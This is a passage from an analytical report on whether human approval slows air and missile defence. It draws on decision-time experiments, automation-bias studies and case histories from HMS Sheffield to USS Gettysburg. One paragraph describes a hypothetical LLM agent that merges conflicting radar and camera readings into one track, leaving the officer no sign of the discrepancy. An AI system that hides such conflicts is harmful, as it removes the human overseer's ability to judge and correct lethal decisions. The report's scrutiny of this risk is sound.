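Here H is the share of enemies the subject fires on, F is the share of friends the subject fires on, and z converts each share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A person who fires on 95% of enemies and 5% of friends has a d′ of 3.3. If F rises to 20%, d′ falls to 2.5. Bryant and Smith found a strong shift towards firing but no significant change in d′. However, d′ has to fall when F rises and H stays level, so the subjects probably also lost some ability to tell friend from enemy, and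 the sample was too small to show it.

The ten seconds in this experiment were the age of the data, but ARI cites it for an upper limit of about ten seconds, beyond which waiting has real disadvantages. Bryant and Smith did not analyse how long the subjects took to decide, and they called the choice of ten seconds "somewhat arbitrary". A soldier who studies a live map for ten more seconds gets newer information. The finding matters more for distant commanders who approve shots from a delayed picture. If the picture is ten seconds old, an airliner flying at 250 metres per second has already moved 2.5 km from the position shown, however quickly the commander decides.

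### Automation bias and quiet watches

Automation bias can lead an operator to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm, or to act on a wrong recommendation. The opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had either ten or seven seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong, and the researchers described its source as either well tested or still in testing.

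Cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as civilians. They switched more often for well-tested sources (8.5%) than for others (4.6%), while the civilians' rate hardly varied. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, civilians switched to wrong AI advice in 9% of the trials the researchers analysed. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to bias, and suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain this.

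Another explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. In practice rounds without time pressure, they got 77% right. The civilians got 52%, about what guessing would give, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The comparison also doesn't show whether a shorter deadline makes bias worse. ARI says it does, citing a 2004 paper by Mary Cummings on automated aids for urgent decisions.

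Automation bias reduces the value of human approval even if the operator is fast. Suppose a system raises 100 alerts, 90 of them for real attackers. If the operator accepts every alert, the system fires on the same tracks as it would with no operator, including the ten harmless ones, but fires later. An operator who refuses half of the harmless tracks and one in 20 attackers prevents five wrong engagements but lets four or five attackers through.

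Long, quiet watches make complacency worse. Cowen and Williams list monotony, fatigue, boredom and long periods with few critical decisions among its causes, and recommend regular practice with simulated emergencies. Reliable equipment can have the same effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A crew whose system has been right for months may therefore be more likely to miss the system's first mistake.

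A person who has been idle also needs time to recover. Lu and colleagues cite simulator research in which drivers took up to 20 or 40 seconds to regain fully stable control of the car. Laboratory studies probably underestimate this delay. Martens and Zhang note that participants know they are in an experiment, so they expect something to happen, whereas a sentry at four in the morning usually has no reason to.

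### From drivers and students to trained crews

Air-defence crews probably need less time than drivers did in some of these studies. Lu and colleagues' participants were still improving at 20 seconds because drivers have to infer another car's speed from changes in the scene, whereas a radar console shows the speed as a number. Training also helps. Participants who drove more often placed the cars and judged their speeds more accurately, and air-defence crews rehearse on their own equipment for far longer than any volunteer in these studies did.

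Other times are probably too short. Lu and colleagues recruited at an engineering university, where people tend to have above-average spatial skills. Their participants were alert, watched simple traffic that never braked or changed lanes, and only had to remember the scene, not make a decision. Drivers can also recognize a car by sight, whereas a dot on a radar screen may be a missile or an airliner. Kaza and colleagues' volunteers had a decision tree showing what to check, while a real crew may have to deal with missing or contradictory data.

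The stakes are also hard to reproduce in an experiment. In Bryant and Smith's pilot studies, subjects worried so much about shooting their own side that they were reluctant to fire at all. For the main experiments, the researchers told subjects that the enemy planned to attack an orphanage and stressed that every attacker had to be stopped. So willingness to fire depends partly on the briefing, which in a real unit comes from commanders. Real crews may also die if they wait, a risk the volunteers did not face.

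The general pattern probably applies to trained crews better than the exact times do. Trained people also find an object before they can judge what it will do, and run out of time if enough tracks appear at once. But an experiment with students cannot show whether an experienced officer needs four seconds or 12 for a particular kind of track. Finding that out would require testing crews on their own consoles, including with surprise alerts late in a watch.

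### What decision aids gain

Electronic identification saves the most time on a single step. The vehicle system that Bryant and Smith describe returns an answer in under a second, while the volunteers in Kaza and colleagues' study took 9 to 15 seconds to check manually. But if no reply comes, the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder, and the officer still has to work out which.

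Kaza and colleagues tried to reduce the operator's load by sending on only the tracks where a human check would help most. Their software estimates the probability p that a track is hostile. They gave a missed hostile track a cost of 12 and a false alarm a cost of 8. If the software decides alone, the expected cost is the smaller of 12p and 8(1 − p). If the operator decides, it is

8(1 − p)F + 12p(1 − H)

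where H and F are the operator's detection and false alarm rates at the current workload. The software refers the tracks for which the operator lowers the cost most. At p = 0.4, the cost is 4.8 for the software alone and about 0.8 for an operator who follows the decision tree. At p = 0.02, the software does slightly better, with 0.24 against 0.39, so a referral would waste the operator's time.

In a test with fourteen people and batches of 30 tracks, choosing the referrals in this way gave a significantly lower total cost than sending seven tracks to the operator regardless of what the software had observed. In computer simulations with a range of settings, the reduction was at least 15%. The method works by leaving most tracks, usually more than 20 out of 30, to the software, and no person checks those. It does not make anyone faster at judging a track.

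An aid also takes time to give advice. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), a virtual-reality experiment with a simulated drone, participants had about two and a half seconds to respond to a target. One version of the AI assistant gave instant advice that was right 78% of the time, while the other took 0.9 to 1.6 seconds but was right 90% of the time. Participants who waited for the more accurate advice had at most 1.6 seconds left to respond. The same delay would matter much less in an 18-second window, and a crew would have good reason to prefer the more accurate aid.

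The largest reported savings in staff and time come from planned attacks. Kahn and colleagues describe how 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data to identify targets, to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. In the war against Iran, the system reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. These figures don't show how much time could be saved in the last seconds before a missile hits a ship.

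The time an aid saves also depends on how people use it. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots used AI support to choose an airport in airline-style diversion decisions. Some deliberately ignored the recommendation until they had made up their own minds, then used it to confirm their choice. This gives them a second opinion and some protection against automation bias, but it saves little time because they still have to do the full assessment themselves.

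Aids that interpret the data before a person sees it could save more time. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that when agents built on large language models do this, human judgement has little effect. In one hypothetical case, a radar measures a vehicle at 45 miles per hour and a camera measures 38. The agent attributes the difference to delay and viewing angle and shows a single vehicle. If there were really two, the officer would see only one track and no sign that the readings differed. Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents. If they do use them this way, extra time would help the officer only if the console also showed the original readings.

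## Attacks that were met too late

Only records of real attacks can show how often delays in deciding have led to deaths. In five of the six attacks below, a missile or drone hit the protected force before any weapon engaged it. In the sixth, a destroyer's gun, its last line of defense, stopped the missile about a mile away.

| Attack | Time from first warning or detection to impact | Dead and wounded |
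|---|---|---|
| HMS Sheffield, South Atlantic, 4 May 1982 | about 7 minutes | 20 dead, 26 wounded |
| USS Stark, Persian Gulf, 17 May 1987 | roughly 10 minutes | 37 dead, 21 wounded |
| INS Hanit, off Beirut, 14 July 2006 | no warning; about a minute of missile flight | 4 dead |
| Tower 22, Jordan, 28 January 2024 | about 4 minutes | 3 dead, more than 70 wounded |
| USS Gravely, Red Sea, 30 January 2024 | not public; no impact | none |
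| Port Shuaiba, Kuwait, 1 March 2026 | no detection; about 10 seconds of sound | 6 dead, 35 wounded |

A delay in approval can explain a loss only if the defenders had recognised the attack and had a working weapon ready, but were still waiting for permission when the missile or drone arrived.

### HMS Sheffield

Sheffield was one of three British destroyers guarding the aircraft carriers during the Falklands War. *The Falklands War Part 9* (2018), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, reconstructs the attack. At 13:56 GMT the crew of a neighbouring destroyer, HMS Glasgow, picked up radar signals from two approaching Argentine aircraft and warned the fleet by radio. By 14:00 they had found the aircraft on their own radar and reported them again. They also went to action stations and fired chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that lures radar-guided missiles away. The aircraft launched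 two Exocet missiles at 14:02, and one hit Sheffield about a minute later.

Sheffield's crew had a receiver like Glasgow's, but they had shut it down because it could not work while the ship was using its satellite link. The officer in charge of air defence was having coffee in the wardroom and his assistant had gone to the toilet, according to Beedall, a defence analyst who quotes from the navy's board of inquiry. The officer coordinating the fleet's air defence from the carrier Invincible dismissed Glasgow's contacts as false. He had some reason to doubt them, since there had been many false alarms in the preceding days, unusual atmospheric conditions were putting realistic false tracks on radar screens, and no second ship had confirmed the signals, which Sheffield was best placed to do.

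The decision was wrong rather than slow, and Sheffield's officers did not need to wait for it. Glasgow's crew had gone to action stations and fired chaff on their own initiative. The board thought the attack might have failed "if all the right reactions had been taken quickly". It also found that officers on Sheffield's bridge were "mesmerised" by the approaching missile and did not warn the crew. Hansard (2001), the record of the British Parliament, lists 20 dead and 26 injured.

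Even an alert crew would have had few weapons to use. Sheffield's Sea Dart missiles were designed for targets at medium and high altitude, and its only close-range weapons were two hand-operated 20 mm guns. Naval Gazing makes a very rough guess that Sea Dart would have had a 40% chance of stopping the missile with the crew at their stations, and says chaff would probably have worked. Chaff needs only a quick order, and even the minute after launch was long enough to give one. Naval Gazing also says that Phalanx, the automatic gun that the navy bought soon afterwards, would probably have destroyed the missile. Missiles later hit two ships whose crews had not activated their automatic defences.

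### USS Stark and INS Hanit

An Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark, apparently by mistake, while the ship was patrolling the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. The US Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, found that the crew had known about the aircraft well beforehand. An American radar aircraft had reported it, and Stark's own radar tracked it for roughly ten minutes before the first missile struck. Iraqi aircraft often flew over the Gulf and the Americans did not regard them as hostile, so the watch was slow to react when this one turned towards the ship.

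The missiles were in the air for about two minutes. During that time the crew radioed the pilot to ask for identification, but they did not realise that missiles were coming until a lookout saw one, seconds before it hit. The Phalanx gun was on standby. The crew armed the chaff launchers only at the last moment and never fired them.

The investigation also found that the rules of engagement allowed the captain to fire in self-defence without waiting to be hit first. Stark's officers therefore failed to act because they did not see the need, not because they were waiting for permission from a headquarters.

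Phalanx might have saved the ship if it had been in automatic mode. Its range is so short that the crew could have left it in that mode without endangering the Iraqi pilot, who was about 20 nautical miles away when he fired. However, the gun was near the stern and the missiles came from ahead, on the port side, so the ship might have had to turn to give it a clear shot.

The Israeli corvette INS Hanit was about ten nautical miles off Beirut when Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, hit it with an anti-ship missile. At a little under the speed of sound, a missile takes about a minute to cover that distance. Hanit carried both interceptor missiles and a Phalanx gun, but neither engaged. The Israeli navy had not expected Hezbollah to have such a missile, and the crew had not readied the ship's defences. A prepared crew might have been able to approve a shot within that minute.

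### USS Gravely

On 30 January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. Destroyers in the Red Sea had usually stopped such missiles eight miles or more away. US officials told CNN about the incident the next day.

A subsonic missile covers a mile in a little over five seconds, so approval sought at that distance would probably have come too late. The crew had probably set the gun to fire automatically, although the public accounts do not give its mode. If so, authorising fire in advance may have saved lives.

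It is less clear why the missile got so close. An officer may have hesitated over an earlier shot, the radar may have detected the missile late, or a first interceptor may have missed. The Gravely incident is good evidence that automatic fire is useful in the last few seconds, but without a published timeline it provides little evidence about whether human approval was too slow before then.

### Tower 22

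Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan near the borders with Syria and Iraq, housed about 350 troops and supported a US outpost in Syria. The US Army's investigation of the attack runs to more than 4,500 pages, and the army withheld more than half of them. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the rest under the Freedom of Information Act and spoke to the families of the dead.

Iranian-backed militias had been attacking American bases in the region for months, but senior commanders considered Tower 22 less exposed than most. Soldiers there were growing uneasy. In October 2023 a drone came down outside the perimeter, and in the following weeks troops saw small reconnaissance drones that they struggled to detect or disable.

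About four months before the attack, Army Central, the army's headquarters for the Middle East, refused the base a system that could shoot down drones. Only one was available, and troops in the United States needed it to prepare for deployment. The army also refused a request for a radar better at detecting drones. The base therefore had only electronic defences, which try to disable a drone or push it off course.

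The investigation gives this sequence for the morning of 28 January:

- Just after 4:00: the base receives a report that a militia-linked channel on the messaging service Telegram has posted plans for a drone attack. The second-in-command tells the watch team to "stay vigilant".
- 5:30: the team watches an American drone finish a surveillance flight.
- 5:31: an unknown object appears on the screen, approaching from the south. The team and the base's surveillance camera stay on the friendly drone as it comes in to land.
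- 5:35: troops hear a low whirring like a lawnmower, and the attack drone explodes in the living quarters.

Nobody had assessed the unknown object as a threat or told the base to take cover. The alarm came only after the explosion, when a leader burst into the operations centre and asked how the team had missed the drone. The blast killed Sergeant Kennedy Sanders, Staff Sergeant William Rivers and Sergeant Breonna Moffett. The Post counted more than 70 others wounded. ABC News' *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack* gives 47, which may be an earlier figure.

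Four minutes is much longer than most missile attacks allow. At the speed of a Geran-2, a drone would have been about 12 km away when it appeared on the screen. The watch team told investigators that they had seen no drone, only two objects that they took for birds or thought were too far away to matter, so they did not spend the time deciding whether to fire. The radar could not distinguish drones from other objects. The team was also exhausted, and the army later cut the night shift from 12 hours to eight. The militia may have timed the attack for the landing, when the base had a limited view of other aircraft.

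The investigators also blamed unclear authority. An enlisted leader ran the night shift instead of an officer, although the base considered night the most likely time for an attack. The crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions", even with the base in imminent danger. Troops were confused about who was responsible for what, and the investigators called the base's drills inadequate.

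It is hard to know how much the crew's lack of authority mattered. If they really took the object for a bird, they had no decision to refer to anyone, and more authority would not have helped. Authority matters more when a crew notices an object and cannot identify it. Someone then has to choose between waking 350 people for what may be a bird and waiting for a clearer picture. A crew that doubts its right to give the order is more likely to wait. If that happened here, the lack of authority may have kept the crew from warning the sleeping soldiers, but it did not delay a shot.

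Instant permission to fire would have helped little, because the base had nothing that could shoot the drone down. Even the electronic defences might have failed, because cutting the drone's radio link would not have stopped it if it was following a programmed route, though interfering with its navigation might have. Later another drone approached, and an air defence system at Tanf Garrison, the US base 13 miles away in Syria, shot it down.

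An automatic gun could have helped at Tower 22 if the base had had one and the crew had left it on. But the attack drone arrived while a friendly drone was landing, when a careful crew might have switched the gun off. The gun would also have had to tell the two apart within minutes, using radar data that had not let the crew recognise either as a drone.

Four officers faced disciplinary action, according to the family of one of the dead. The investigators faulted the base's leaders for not appreciating the risk of an attack, but more senior commanders had also judged the risk low and had refused both the weapon and the radar.

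### Port Shuaiba

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel launched a war against Iran, an Iranian drone hit an American operations centre at Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait, and killed six army reservists. The army's inquiry into the attack ended in June, and the army began briefing the families in mid-November, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. The army has not released its report to the public, but news organisations obtained a heavily redacted copy of nearly 400 pages in early December.

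AP's *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports from that copy that neither radar nor any other defensive measure detected the drone, and that no alarm sounded before it struck. Soldiers had been in bunkers since an earlier alarm at 7:00. At about 9:38 the port's loudspeaker announced the all-clear, so they took off their protective gear and went back to work. The drone came through the roof of the command post just before 10:00. ABC News adds that soldiers heard an unfamiliar sound for about ten seconds before the explosion.

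The times are not exact. Survivors told CBS News that the all-clear came at around 9:15 and the strike about half an hour later (*Army survivors of deadly attack in Kuwait dispute Pentagon's account*, 2026). In both versions, the soldiers left their shelters well before the drone hit. A person familiar with the findings also told The Washington Post that the drone was a jet-powered Shahed and dived vertically onto the building, according to *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026). An unnamed source is weaker evidence than the report itself, but a steep dive could help explain why the soldiers had so little warning.

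Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth initially called the drone a "squirter", meaning one that got through the defences of a fortified position. One injured soldier told CBS News that this was false, because the unit had no means of defending itself. The army found that no sensor picked up the drone, which makes Hegseth's account misleading even if other bases were well defended. American and allied forces intercepted most of the missiles and drones that Iran launched, but no crew had a chance to engage this one.

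Survivors also say that commanders knew the port was poorly protected and refused to improve it. Some of the strongest evidence is in the army's own report. AP's *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* quotes sworn statements from soldiers who tried to get a counter-drone system before the attack. One was told it was "not a priority" for the site. Another said the army had refused a request for overhead cover because another location needed the resources more. Soldiers had also seen small quadcopters hovering over the port the night before and had no way to shoot them down.

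Hegseth disputes that any such request was refused. He told a hearing in July that "there was not a single drone or defense request denied at any level", as quoted in a letter from Senator Tammy Baldwin (2026) to the head of US Central Command. Baldwin says this contradicts what soldiers told The Washington Post. The army's report says that all American bases in Kuwait had layered defences against missiles and drones, but AP had earlier found that the port's only air defence was a Patriot battery more than ten miles away, which was poorly suited to drones. The sworn statements make it likely that soldiers asked for more protection and did not get it, but they do not establish that the system they wanted would have detected this drone.

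Accounts of the warnings conflict as well. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly, Warren, Blumenthal, and Gillibrand Investigate Hegseth’s Failure to Protect Troops* (2026) repeats a report that no warning or siren preceded the strike, and the army found the same. The senators also quote a service member who had seen intelligence that put the port on a list of Iranian targets. But the army chose the port partly because planners thought its commercial importance would deter an attack, and one soldier told investigators that briefers had described the threat as fairly low.

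The parts of the report that are open to review recommend no disciplinary action. According to a US official in AP's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*, the investigators were meant to establish facts, and looking for wrongdoing would have required a different kind of inquiry. Some Democratic lawmakers doubt that the army can judge itself. The Washington Post's *Lawmakers will investigate Iranian attack that killed 6 U.S. troops* (2026) reports that they opened their own inquiry, partly because the army had first assigned the review to a mid-ranking officer from the affected unit.

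None of these disputes concerns permission to fire. Requests for equipment went unmet in the days before the attack. On the morning of the attack, there was no track for anyone to approve firing on, so an automatic weapon relying on the same sensors would not have fired either.

### How many attacks succeeded because approval was pending

The inquiries and press accounts point to several causes, and most of the attacks have more than one.

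| Cause of late fire | Attacks | Could automatic fire have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Not detected | Port Shuaiba | no, unless the weapon had better sensors |
| Not recognised | Sheffield, Stark, Tower 22 | possibly, if the weapon recognised what the crew missed |
| No suitable weapon | Sheffield, Tower 22, probably Port Shuaiba | no, the base or ship first needed the weapon |
| Defence switched off or on standby | Stark, Hanit | probably, if the crew had activated it |
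| Authority unclear | Tower 22 | not with the equipment on the base |
| Approval still pending | none known | does not apply |

The table omits Gravely because the reason for its late interception is not public. There is no evidence that the crew in any of the five attacks that hit had recognised the attacker, had a weapon ready and was waiting for permission when the missile or drone struck.

Someone who favours automatic defences could object that this definition of human delay is too narrow, because Stark and Hanit had weapons that might have stopped the missiles but nobody had activated them. If human delay includes every case in which a weapon did not fire because a person did not act, it may account for two of the five losses. This is a fair argument for leaving a last line of defence on automatic when an attack is possible. It is a weaker argument against human approval, because neither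 crew had been asked to approve anything, and a faster approval procedure would not have helped officers who did not know that a missile was coming.

Five attacks are also too few to show that slow approval is rare. Even if slow approval caused the losses in 45% of successful attacks, a random sample of five would include no such case about one time in 20. These five are not a random sample. They are well known because people died, and the published versions of some inquiries have large gaps. If an officer took too long over a first shot but a second one succeeded, there may have been no inquiry at all.

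The attacks are also a poor test of human approval in the situations where it is most likely to fail, because none of the five crews had to approve shots at a supersonic missile or during a saturation attack. Sheffield and Stark each faced two subsonic missiles, and a single drone hit Tower 22. Port Shuaiba was hit during a huge Iranian barrage, but the drone never reached an operator's queue.

Automatic fire would most plausibly have helped on Stark and Hanit, where the weapons were already aboard. On Hanit, however, it might also have fired on one of the Israeli aircraft operating off Lebanon.

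## Fast defences that hit the wrong target

After the attack on Stark, American commanders in the Persian Gulf received revised rules of engagement, which made clear that a captain did not have to be shot at before responding and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect the ship and its crew. Just over a year later, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in the Gulf. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes the change of rules in his endorsement of the official inquiry into the shootdown, printed in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

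In each of the five incidents below, a crew expecting an attack took a friendly or civilian aircraft for the attacker.

| Aircraft | Time for a decision | What the crew believed it was | Who or what fired | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 3 July 1988 | less than 5 minutes | F-14 fighter | the ship, on the captain's order | 290 |
| British Tornado, 22 March 2003 | about 1 minute | missile aimed at the battery's radar | the Patriot crew | 2 |
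| US Navy Hornet, 2 April 2003 | not public | ballistic missile | accounts differ | 1 |
| Ukraine International Airlines 752, 8 January 2020 | less than 1 minute | cruise missile | the operator, without the required permission | 176 |
| Two US Navy Super Hornets, 22 December 2024 | not public; about 1 minute between shots | anti-ship cruise missiles | the ship, on the captain's decision | none |

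### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian military aircraft also used. The Airbus was in the air for seven minutes. By the time Captain Will Rogers learned of a possible threat, he had less than five minutes to decide. The aircraft was closing at five or six miles a minute, and he wanted to fire before it came much nearer than ten miles. Firing by then would leave room for another shot and keep a fighter from getting close enough to use its missiles.

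The crew first labelled the track "unidentified assumed hostile". An operator then picked up a military identification code and announced an F-14, but the airliner was not sending that code. The operator had set the equipment to listen for replies from around the airfield, and it did not follow the target unless someone adjusted it by hand, so the code may have come from another aircraft. According to Snopes, the ship's consoles showed only a code that both military and civilian aircraft use.

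The reports of the aircraft's altitude were correct until it was about 15 miles away. Then an officer began to report that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might, when it was actually climbing. It was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired. The decision to fire came 20 to 30 seconds after the first false report. Aegis, the ship's combat system, had collected accurate data, but its large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and officers had to look back and forth between displays. Crowe recommended correcting both problems.

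The crew also tried to reach the pilot by radio, four times on a military emergency frequency and three times on a civilian one. They did not try the air traffic control frequencies, where, as Snopes points out, an airline pilot was most likely to respond. All 290 people aboard died, as a State Department official recalls in ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), a collection of diplomats' oral histories.

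Crowe concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably and that Iran bore the main responsibility, because its gunboats had started the fight and its authorities had let an airliner fly into it. He also argued that the crew's errors had not been critical, because even without the F-14 label they would have faced an unidentified aircraft that had come from a military airfield, was flying at the ship and was ignoring its calls. If he was right, more accurate reports would not have saved the passengers, because the crew treated any aircraft as hostile until they had proof that it was not.

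Crowe's argument is weakest on altitude, because he conceded that a descent could be a "significant indicator" and might have confirmed a decision that was already forming. He had also publicly repeated some of the errors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he at first announced that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its air corridor. The inquiry found that it was slower, climbing and inside the corridor.

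### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission. Both crew members died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent an identification query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. According to The Cove, a professional education site of the Australian Army, three minutes passed between the classification and the destruction of the Tornado, including the interceptor's flight.

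The British board found that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. A reply from this equipment would have prevented Patriot from classifying the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The board also thought Patriot's criteria for such missiles should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. They covered models from all over the world, and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet them.

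The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. A wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The American inquiry was less critical of the system. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence by the crew, who had followed procedures. These findings are compatible with the British board's judgement that the crew's rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft.

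Eleven days later, another Patriot shot down a US Navy Hornet. Its pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and died instantly, according to The Register (2004). The Patriot crew believed they were facing a ballistic missile.

A person's role in this launch is less clear. The AI Incident Database, which carries a copy of The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), lists the pilot's death as following "approval to fire". But Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in his book *Army of None* that the battery was in automatic mode with its launchers on standby, and that the missiles launched as soon as the crew obeyed an order to make the launchers ready. If so, the person who gave the order may have authorised a shot while meaning only to prepare for one.

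### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences prepared for retaliation. A few hours later, a short-range Tor missile unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard.

Iran's civil aviation investigators attributed the error to several failures. The crew had moved the launcher and not realigned it properly, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be approaching Tehran from another direction. The operator took it for a cruise missile and tried to report it, but the message did not get through. Procedure required a superior's permission to fire, but the operator fired without it less than a minute after detecting the aircraft,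 and fired a second missile about 30 seconds later.

The Guards' aerospace commander said the operator had only ten seconds to decide. Even if this is accurate, the operator knew that nobody had answered, and the procedure in that case was to hold fire. A Canadian government team concluded in 2021 that the operator had probably acted alone, but it also held more senior Iranian officials responsible, partly because they had left the airspace open to civilian flights while expecting an attack.

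### USS Gettysburg

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. On the night of 21 December 2024, Truman's aircraft attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis struck back sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. The group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, a US official told TWZ (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*).

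Gettysburg's crew had little practice working with the carrier. They had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and a shortage of supply tankers had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Nobody from the cruiser helped plan the strike. Many in its combat information center, where the crew run the ship's weapons, did not know when or how the jets would return.

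Two systems should have shown them which aircraft were friendly. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) sends an aircraft a coded query that only a friendly transponder can answer correctly. Link 16 is a data network through which aircraft report their identity and position. Both had been failing for weeks. Link 16 went down for about three hours that evening, Air Force Times reports, and IFF sometimes showed old replies or failed to match a reply to a track. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on duty during the shootdown did not know that IFF was not working.

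At about the same time, one watch was handing over to the next and the ship's helicopter was landing. The landing required the crew to reduce the main radar's coverage until shortly before the engagement. The radar aircraft overhead also had a fault. The crew thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. When Super Hornets approached the carrier, the system showed them as "unknown", and the team in the combat information center mistook them for Houthi cruise missiles.

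Gettysburg fired two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT, when it was already 22 December in the Red Sea. The two aviators in the first jet saw a missile rise from the cruiser and assumed it was meant for a drone. Then it turned towards them, and they ejected before it hit. Rescuers recovered both. The crew of the second jet saw the explosion, then another missile coming at them. The pilot accelerated and both men prepared to eject, but the missile's motor burned out and it passed one or two plane lengths behind them. The cruiser's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

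Investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said people at several levels could have prevented it, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They found that watchstanders across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not speak up firmly enough when something looked wrong.

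The equipment contributed too. The Aviationist's account includes the faults in IFF and the radar aircraft, although it says that no mechanical failure played a part. A navy official told TWZ that the IFF problem also affected other ships, and the navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

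A rough calculation shows why it mattered that the watch did not know about the IFF fault. Suppose a crew sees one attacker for every ten friendly aircraft, and attackers never send a valid reply. If 1% of friendly aircraft fail to reply, a silent track is an attacker about 91% of the time. If the equipment misses 20% of friendly replies, the figure falls to 33%. Officers who believe the system works will therefore be far too confident that a silent track is an attacker, even if they reason correctly.

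Some sailors may have had better information. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that one operator on Gettysburg received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted the radar coverage. He says another recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the report got stuck in the computer. Eyer wrote before the navy published its findings and does not name his sources, so these details are less certain, but they fit the later finding, quoted by The Washington Times (2025), that "multiple data points" should have shown the jets were friendly.

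### A veto also takes time

Gettysburg's captain could fire without the admiral's approval. Eyer explains that strike groups use "command by negation", under which the air defence commander acts unless a superior intervenes. The admiral and the battle watch captain, who stood watch for the admiral, could therefore veto the cruiser's engagements.

At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the display had earlier shown as a cruise missile. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Investigators concluded that the admiral should have stopped the shot at the second jet.

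A veto takes time, just as an approval does. It prevents a shot only if the supervisor's order reaches the weapon's crew before launch. For the second jet, the order took almost five minutes to reach the crew after the first sign of a mistake, but the launch came after about a minute at most. For the first jet, the radio call came too late to help, so the supervisors would have had to notice the mistake without it. An order to break off an engagement can sometimes still work after launch, but only during the seconds the missile is in flight.

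The veto may also have been slow because a cease-fire could have led to many deaths on the carrier if the tracks had been cruise missiles. The battle watch captain was on another ship and had reason to think that the cruiser's crew knew more about their own targets. An unsure officer in that position is likely to say nothing.

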